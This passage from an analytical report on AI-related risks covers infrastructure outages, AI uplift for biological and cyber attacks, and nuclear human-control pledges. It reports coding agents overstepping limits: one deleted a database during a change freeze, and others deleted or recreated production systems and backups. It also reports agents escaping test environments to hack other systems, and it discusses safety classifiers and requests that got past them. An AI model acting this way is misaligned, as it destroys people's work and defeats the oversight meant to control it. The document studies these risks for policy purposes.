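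CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund's contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. These small shares are weak evidence that the sale was harmless, because much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders when buyers were scarce.

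### When data centres leave the grid together

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a power line in an area with many data centres. Equipment at both ends of the line repeatedly tried to reconnect it, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the line's protection cleared all of them correctly.

About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid anyway. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces most of this to a rule that many of the data centres shared. If the voltage dips three times within a minute, the data centre switches to its own backup power and stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts dropped off the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Reconnecting a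 line automatically and protecting computers from an unreliable supply are both sensible, but the two rules worked badly together.

When a grid loses customers, it is left with too much generation and its voltage rises. In 2024 operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that raises it. A larger disconnection of customers followed in Virginia on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest that the regional grid operator PJM has experienced. A cable pulled loose from a high-voltage line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made a joint overheat. About 3,000 megawatts of data centres switched to backup power. The voltage rose, and about a minute later another 1,100 megawatts switched too.

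Dominion, the local utility, had a net loss of about 22% of its load, according to the preliminary estimate. Automatic equipment and operators lowered the voltage, PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour. An official quoted by PJM said the data centres were too sensitive and disconnecting too early. NERC expects to set minimum requirements in 2027 for staying connected.

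These buildings also handle much of the world's ordinary internet traffic, so not all of the megawatts can be attributed to AI. But AI is adding to the problem. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports NERC's warning that companies are developing data centres for AI and cryptocurrency faster than the power plants and lines needed to support them are being built.

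### Rising voltage in Spain and Portugal

In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the voltage rose further each time a group of generators disconnected. Many of them had been keeping it down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that does no useful work but affects the voltage, and they stopped doing so when they disconnected. It was the first blackout of this kind in continental Europe, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

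Several earlier choices had made the blackout more likely. Spain let its main lines run at up to 435 kilovolts, close to the voltage at which generators disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they produced less electricity, even if the voltage was already too high. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) adds that operators had just calmed swings in the flow of power using methods that raised the voltage, though it was still within limits.

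The automatic load shedding that followed may have made things worse, because customers' equipment absorbs reactive power too. Spain and Portugal lost their entire load, more than 31,000 megawatts. The rest of Europe was unaffected, apart from a small area of southern France.

### Amazon's missing address

The cloud outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a problem with a single address. Computers find one another through the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into numerical addresses. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses software to update the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services depend on. One part of the software plans the updates, and three separate programs carry them out.

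One of the three programs fell far behind. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, a newer one was in use, and the program overwrote it. A second program, which was deleting old plans, then deleted the plan that had just been applied. This left DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia blank, and none of the three programs could repair it, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Amazon had put the programs in separate locations so that one could take over from another, but they all had the same flaw.

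Engineers restored the address after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The outage lasted another 12 hours because other automated systems had fallen behind. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had to reconnect to a huge number of them at once. This took so long that requests expired before the system could finish them, which created more requests. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually limited new work and restarted selected machines.

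Later, automatic health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, and removed working equipment from service. Engineers had to switch off part of that automation too. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack and Snapchat among the affected services.

### Many operators, one model

AI could make failures like these more common if many organisations use the same model. Suppose five companies each use AI to control one of the lines in the earlier example, and each AI has a 1% chance of wrongly disconnecting its line on a difficult day. As with the missile-warning sensors, the errors may be independent if the companies use separate models, but not if they share one.

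| What happens that day | Different models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one line disconnects | 4.9% | 1% |
| Two or more disconnect, so the grid collapses | 0.1% | 1% |

If the five companies share a model, there are fewer occasions when any line fails, but a collapse is ten times more likely. No company could discover this from its own records, because its line fails 1% of the time whether or not it shares a model, so someone would have to compare the records of all five.

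The data centres in Virginia show that this can happen with a simple counting rule. A learned model would be harder to check because it has no written rule to read. Different products can also depend on the same supplier without their users knowing. The October outage took OpenAI's ChatGPT offline, according to the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Companies that relied on ChatGPT would therefore have lost it because of a fault in Amazon's address software.

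### AI agents in live systems

AI agents can also do damage on their own if they have permission to change a live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the Replit assistant that deleted a database in July 2025 did so during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently an instruction that the agent could ignore rather than a lock.

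In December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system that helps customers track their costs. The agent deleted and recreated the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times account summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. Amazon says the cause was user error, in the form of wrongly set access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also says the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers asked about it.

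Narrower permissions would have prevented this, as Amazon says, but the agent's choice of a drastic solution also contributed. The engineers had also not required a second person's approval, as they normally would. Two people might have stopped a colleague who proposed deleting everything, but they have less opportunity to stop an agent that works quickly.

People had even less opportunity to intervene in April 2026, when a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single command deleted the database and that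 the cloud provider's system let the same command delete the backups. Backups that can be deleted this way offer little protection, whether a person or an AI agent sends the command.

These incidents show what can happen when an organisation gives an agent the same permissions as an experienced engineer. They harmed businesses, not hospitals or power grids, and they don't establish how often agents make such mistakes.

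### Could AI have prevented the failures?

Machine learning can help grid operators forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. In the five-line example, an operator who knew that the load would rise from 70 to 85 could arrange more local generation beforehand. However, a lower average forecasting error would not by itself show that AI prevents blackouts, because blackouts are rare and often begin with something no demand forecast covers, such as a loose bolt.

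At about 15:33 in the 2003 blackout, half an hour before the rapid cascade began, ordinary software at the neighbouring company showed that losing a particular line would overload another. The company asked for power flows to be reduced, but the overloaded line disconnected before anyone did so. A better model might have given the warning earlier, but prediction was not the main thing missing, because people would still have had to agree quickly on what to do.

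Detecting faults in the monitoring equipment itself looks more promising. FirstEnergy's charts kept scrolling with flat lines after their computer froze, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. Software could easily have flagged this without AI. A trained model might catch subtler signs of failure, as proposed for missile-warning sensors, but operators would also need to know if that model stopped working.

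AI could make recovery harder if people get less practice at running systems manually. The infrastructure cases are less direct evidence of this than the fall in doctors' detection rates after they began using AI, but recovery in several of them depended on manual work. Amazon's engineers had to repair the blank address by hand, and the company then switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of address records, so doing without that automation for long would take a lot of skilled work. Recovery also depends on having enough staff. Several Amazon engineers said that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents to handle each day, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

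### Hospitals and leaders without power or telephones

A hospital can run on emergency generators for as long as it has fuel. A hospital with a 24-hour supply could have got through the Iberian blackout without deliveries, but would have needed them in the places that waited four days for power in 2003. Deliveries are difficult to arrange if telephones and fuel pumps have also failed.

Generators do not help if the hospital's software runs in a distant data centre that has lost its connection. Doctors would lose access to patients' records and any alerts based on them. If the screens still showed the last data received, staff might take the lack of new sepsis alerts to mean that no more patients were developing sepsis, much as FirstEnergy's operators misread the lack of alarms.

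Telephone lines that depend on the cloud can also fail. During the October outage, people who rang organisations using Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones, error messages or silence, and the organisations' outgoing calls failed. If a health ministry ran its epidemic hotline on such a service, an outage could prevent it from telling callers where to go. The ministry might also mistake the drop in completed calls for a drop in illness.

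National leaders have secure lines for a nuclear crisis, so a public outage would not necessarily cut them off from their commanders. But they would find it harder to reach mayors and hospital managers, and their staff would lose much of the news that helps them interpret a warning of nuclear attack. Leaders would also want to know quickly whether the outage was an accident or an attack. Amazon's engineers took 50 minutes to find the source of a fault in their own system. A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an incoming strike would have far less time.

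## AI help for deliberate attacks with pathogens or on infrastructure

The last section covered accidents, which happen at random moments, whereas an attacker can choose the target and the time. A grid that can survive the loss of any single line may still collapse if someone disables two on a day of high demand. AI might help people carry out such an attack, or make a pathogen and release it deliberately. The best public evidence on biology comes from experiments with novices. There is more evidence on computer systems, because hackers have already used AI in real attacks.

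### Knowledge, skill and scale

To carry out an attack, people have to know what to do and be able to do it. AI could help with both, and it could also let the same people work faster or attack more targets. In rough terms:

expected successful attacks = people who try × share who know enough × share of those who can carry it out

Suppose 1,000 people try to carry out an attack with a pathogen, 1% of them know enough, and 1% of those have the skill. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. If AI gave the knowledge to ten times as many people, the number would rise to 1, but only if the newcomers were as likely to have the skill. They probably would not be, because biologists usually acquire knowledge and skill together over years in a laboratory, while somebody who learned from a chatbot would have only the knowledge.

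This gap hardly exists in software, because an AI agent that can work out how to break into a computer can also enter the commands itself. The attacker can also run a hundred copies of the agent.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested hands-on skill. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials.

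| Measure | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core completion rate the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core completion rate that experts and forecasters predicted | 27% | 12% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant. Participants with language models did better at growing cells, but that result also fell just short of significance. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

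So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If language models had doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence against the very large effect that many people expected, but weak evidence against a modest one.

The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

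*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, all done entirely on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This ratio does not show how accurate they were, since it could mean 21% against 5% or 83% against 20%. The result is very different from that of the laboratory trial, as one would expect if chatbots pass on knowledge much more easily than skill.

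Neither study can establish how much current models would help a novice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models have improved and people are getting better at using them. A model that gave fewer wrong sequences would remove one of the obstacles their participants met. But the trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

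### How developers judge the biological risk

Anthropic sorts its Claude models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts whom Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing a new one.

In *System Card*, a report on its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2 threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

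In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2, partly because of a test in which expert teams used the model to write research plans. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same plans without the model. The equivalent estimate for plans written with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Most participants said they could not have done the task in 16 hours on their own. If 16 hours is two working days, the model made them about seven times as fast. But no plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overstated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

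This looks like a large gain in speed and a small one in judgement, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but points out that nobody has said what score would have changed it. He is also not convinced that such tests would reveal a sudden improvement in advance.

The CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to cover helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. It now requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might have been enough to meet the old threshold.

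The developers' judgements are consistent with the laboratory trial, which measured how much 2025 models helped beginners. Anthropic is deciding whether a 2026 model needs safeguards, and it makes sense to add them before anyone has proved the danger is real.

### What safeguards cost

Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that block dangerous requests. Few people who ask about biology want to make a weapon, so these classifiers have the same base-rate problem as a missile alarm. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one, including many from people who work on vaccines and treatments.

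*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85%. The model still blocked work in virology and toxicology. In the example, an 85% cut in wrongful blocks would leave about 150 for each malicious request. Outsiders can't easily check whether the change also let more dangerous requests through.

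Developers can still discover requests that got past a classifier. In September, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that some of the users belonged to state-backed research groups. The headline overstates the evidence, because the same experiment can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. The number of cases Anthropic missed is also unknown, as is the number involving models from developers that do not look for such use.

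### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order provide another check, which works whatever AI model a customer has used. Their software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and staff examine the close matches. AI design tools could weaken this check because they can propose proteins that may act like a known toxin but have a different sequence.

A team led by Microsoft researchers tested this possibility on several screening programs and published the results in *Science* in 2025. The programs missed many of the redesigned proteins. The team told the suppliers before publishing, and after an update the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team ran the tests only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

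AI can also design entire simple viruses. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used it to design about 300 versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked. The researchers had excluded viruses that infect people from the model's training data. They were also expert biologists with a good laboratory, so their success is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

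Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, argues that American rules leave gaps in the screening of orders, and notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily in the five cases. In the short term, closing these gaps may do more than improving the screening software, because a customer who can order from a company that does not screen does not need an AI-designed disguise.

### The model that Anthropic held back

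On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies that make or protect widely used software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

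Others suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two abilities an attacker needs: finding a flaw in a program and building an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to make the program do something it should not.

Mythos Preview was a real jump in AI capability on exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but their tests often used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or were too easy to separate the two models.

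The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May 2026 was 262% higher than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools.

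The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model's largest improvement was in simulated attacks with many steps. One of the institute's simulations, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI, and no other model had completed it in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Quinn reports on the Scottish technology site DIGIT that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

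### AI in real intrusions

Attackers were already using AI before Mythos. *5 Takes on Mythos* points out that the International AI Safety Report treated cyberattacks with AI as largely hypothetical in 2025, but that the 2026 edition records real ones in which state-level groups had AI carry out part of the work autonomously. Anthropic described one such campaign in November 2025, in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Claude did most of the work, though it sometimes reported passwords that were useless.

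That campaign was espionage. The hackers mostly used ordinary tools, but Claude let a few people attack many organisations at once. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters.

To cause a blackout, an attacker who has broken into a power company's computers must also understand the equipment well enough to misuse it. Hackers did this in Ukraine in December 2015, without AI, and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the supply within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. AI could speed up an attacker's preparation by explaining unfamiliar equipment, but it would not stop staff from using manual switches. A company that had replaced its manual switches, or had let its staff forget how to use them, would take longer to recover.

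### Why power and water companies patch slowly

Software makers respond to a flaw by publishing a patch, which users have to install. A phone can install it overnight. In a power station or a waterworks, the computer may control pumps or turbines that run all day, and engineers may have to stop this equipment before they can update the computer. Many wait for planned maintenance, which may come only once a year.

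They also have good reason to be careful, because a faulty patch could stop the plant just as an attack could. The equipment's maker therefore usually has to test a patch first. Control equipment often stays in service for decades, and its maker may stop producing patches or go out of business before it is replaced. A small water company may have nobody whose main job is computer security.

A published patch also helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Until a company installs the patch, it is in a race with anyone trying to build an exploit:

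days exposed = days to install the patch − days to build the exploit

If the result is negative, the company is safe from that flaw. The figures in this table are invented.

| System | Days to install the patch | Days exposed if an exploit takes 60 days | Days exposed if it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Office computers, patched monthly | 30 | 0 | 28 |
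| Control system, patched once a year | 365 | 305 | 363 |

Faster exploits matter most for the office computers, which go from safe to exposed for most of the month. The control system was already exposed for most of the year. Its safety has depended less on patching than on the shortage of people able and willing to attack it, and on barriers that separate it from the internet. AI threatens the first protection by making skilled work easier to obtain. It also threatens the second indirectly, because many attackers reach control systems through a company's office network.

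Epoch AI concludes that if models like Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. A browser maker can patch faster, but for a waterworks it is more realistic to cut unnecessary connections to the control system and practise running the pumps by hand.

### Whether defenders find the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They have the source code and can search it for flaws before release, and one repair protects every user who installs it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that the leading models had done a year's worth of its security testing in less than three weeks.

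However, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. As with the search for missile launchers, even a defender with a 90% chance of finding each flaw would usually miss some. But the attacker still has to find one of them, and a flaw that one good model has missed is probably hard for a similar model to find.

Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser supports both sides of this argument. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results on measures of bug discovery. Firefox apparently still had many flaws left to find, and whoever gets the next model first will probably find more.

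So the order in which people get a model matters. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as differential access, which means letting defenders use a capability before others do. In the announcement, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*, Anthropic admitted that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

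The head start should have lasted about seven months if other developers kept to the trend, and it roughly did. Mythos Preview had scored 29% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 76% for Mythos 5.2, although the two companies' models faced different tasks. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells widely, scored 68% with its safeguards switched off.

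Protection therefore depends much more than it did in April on the classifiers around a model, and much less on keeping the model from the public. The classifiers matter because Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards. Anthropic had found no critical way around the safeguards by the time of release.

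Access for defenders has widened too. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and since October security teams have been able to apply for three levels of access. But a defender who relies on a single model can lose access to it. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 from customers for a time, and restored it to some American organisations only after the US government approved.

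### Who gains first

The first to benefit from AI in software are probably organisations that can fix their code quickly and attackers who target those that can't. Large technology companies can make fixes quickly, and they were the first to get Mythos Preview. Many power and water companies are likely victims. When their suppliers find flaws, these companies benefit only after someone installs the patches. Until then, each new patch may help attackers more than it helps the companies. There is no public record so far of AI causing a major blackout or poisoning a water supply, partly because most attackers want money or secrets. A government that has broken into a rival's grid may also prefer to save that access for a war.

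In biology, attackers seem to gain less in the short run, because they still need skill, materials and a laboratory. Defenders also gain slowly. Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 85% of tests of designing a protein to attach to a chosen target, an early step towards some drugs, but later steps take far longer. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December, so instant design would have saved only a few days. AI could save more time against a virus that scientists had not studied, since Moderna's design drew on years of work on related coronaviruses. It may also help to speed up trials and manufacturing.

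Biology also has no equivalent of a software patch. A browser maker can permanently fix a flaw for most of its users within days, but people stay vulnerable to a new pathogen until they are vaccinated or infected, and it keeps spreading in the meantime. A small chance of a successful biological attack could therefore matter more than a large number of successful hacks. Early detection and better screening are worth paying for even if the novices in the laboratory trial were typical.

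The difference between the two fields would shrink if laboratories became more automated. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not hold for language models connected to tools that run laboratory work. Those tools would let a model supply some of the skill that their participants lacked, as models already do in software. Vaccine researchers would benefit from the same machines but, unlike attackers, would still have to wait for clinical trials.

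## Rules and designs meant to keep human judgement in a crisis

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. Most of these promises concern the decision to launch, but past false alarms and mistaken attacks usually began earlier, with a wrong warning or an out-of-date record. To catch these errors, people also need more time and better displays, tests and drills.

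### What the seven states promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this and the other main pledges:

| State | Main pledge | Does it mention the steps before the decision? |
|---|---|---|
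| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) | Yes |
| Britain and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022) | Yes |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) and over all relevant weapons systems (2025) | No |
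| Russia | A decisive role for human involvement and judgement in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) | Not specifically |
| India | Human control over decisions about nuclear weapons (2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Support for human control over decisions on nuclear use, and for a 2024 summit document that repeats the British and French wording | Yes, in the summit document |

"Informing" a decision presumably includes detecting and assessing an attack, so the American, British and French pledges also cover warning and advice. But they don't define what the person has to do at those stages, so an officer who glances at a score and passes it on is arguably involved.

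The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" covers weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop an action that the machine has chosen. Neither definition fits a satellite program that deletes false tracks, because the program has no target to authorise. The Arms Control Association finds that the major nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to put human control into practice. Russia wants to keep phrases such as "meaningful human control" out of international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection is fair, but Russia could help write a definition.

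American law is narrower than the American pledge. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 says AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes one of these safeguards, the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when officers carry out the president's decisions. That step comes after the warning and the advice. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning. The section's official title, given in the legal database AGORA under *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins "Sense of Congress", a form Congress normally uses to express an opinion.

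### The UN resolution and the 2026 treaty conference

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any AI in them. It also urges nuclear-armed states to set out in published doctrines how they will ensure this.

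The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The resolution is not legally binding.

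In a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and repeated their own pledge of human control. The objection has some merit, because the resolution mentions AI's uses for disarmament but not for recognising false alarms. But the resolution does not ban AI from warning systems, and its central demand is close to what the three countries had already promised.

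Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had done so themselves, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Pakistan argued that the resolution left out risks beyond nuclear command systems and overlooked differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime", after supporting a similar one in 2024.

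The May 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which about 190 governments have joined, was another chance to address AI in nuclear command. Early drafts of the final document included language on it, but only Russia opposed the language and negotiators dropped it, according to InDepthNews. The conference then failed to agree on any document, apparently because the United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to fail, which its president called "disastrous for this regime" in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

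On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

### Keeping the pledge and still being misled

Suppose a satellite reports five objects. Software deletes two as debris, labels the other three a probable attack and lists three possible responses. The president picks one and reads out the codes. The United States has kept its promise to China because a human made the decision, but the software determined what the president knew and which responses were listed.

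In March 2026 the commander of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This makes a pledge limited to the launch decision look even less adequate, although the statement does not establish that AI processes missile warnings.

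A person can correct a machine only with enough time, some information that did not come from the machine, and the authority to refuse. Here is how people in several real and possible crises compare:

| Person | Time | Independent information | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | A few minutes | Very little until radar could confirm | Yes, in practice |
| Strategic Air Command's duty officers, June 1980 | A few minutes | Direct satellite and radar readings | Limited by instructions to alert the bombers |
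| US president considering launch on warning | Less than ten minutes | Only what officers and advisers pass on | Yes |
| Missile crew with a valid order | Minutes | None about the warning | No |
| Commanders in Iran, 2026 | Little, because of the pace they had to keep | Satellite images showed the school, but the target record did not | Yes |

None of them had all three. Authority is the easiest to change, because a commander can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon. But giving it to everyone would be risky. If missile crews could refuse a valid order whenever they doubted the warning, the president could no longer rely on them to launch. Officers who assess the warning are better placed to object, because they can see the sensor readings and nobody has ordered a launch yet.

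### Displays that make people think

A confidence score may seem the obvious way to show uncertainty, but it can mislead. In the earlier example, a sensor that detects 99% of attacks raises an alarm that has only a 0.1% chance of being real in peacetime. An officer who sees "99%" on the screen could easily confuse the two. A clearer display would show how much the alarm should change the odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × [P(alarm | attack) ÷ P(alarm | no attack)]

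For that sensor the ratio is 990, so if the odds of an attack were one in a million before the alarm, they are about one in a thousand after it. Officers could then argue openly about the starting odds.

The evidence for showing people an AI model's confidence is modest. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make their decisions more accurate, probably because they knew little that the model didn't. Early-warning officers with separate access to radar might do better. With a language model, staff can also ask the same question several times and show the leader how much the answers vary.

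Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not eliminate it, and people liked the most effective ones least.

But people who answer before seeing the AI's answer can also become stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first is therefore most useful where the machine's errors are worse than the person's, or where a disagreement automatically brings in somebody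 else. A missile-warning conference could use this design by having one officer read the satellite data and another the radar data before anyone sees a combined score.

Such a conference also needs independent sensors. The military could process satellite and radar data with separate models from different suppliers, and not count a combined score as one of the two required sources. This would reduce shared errors but not remove them, because both suppliers might train their models on the same simulated attacks.

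### Tests, drills and manual controls

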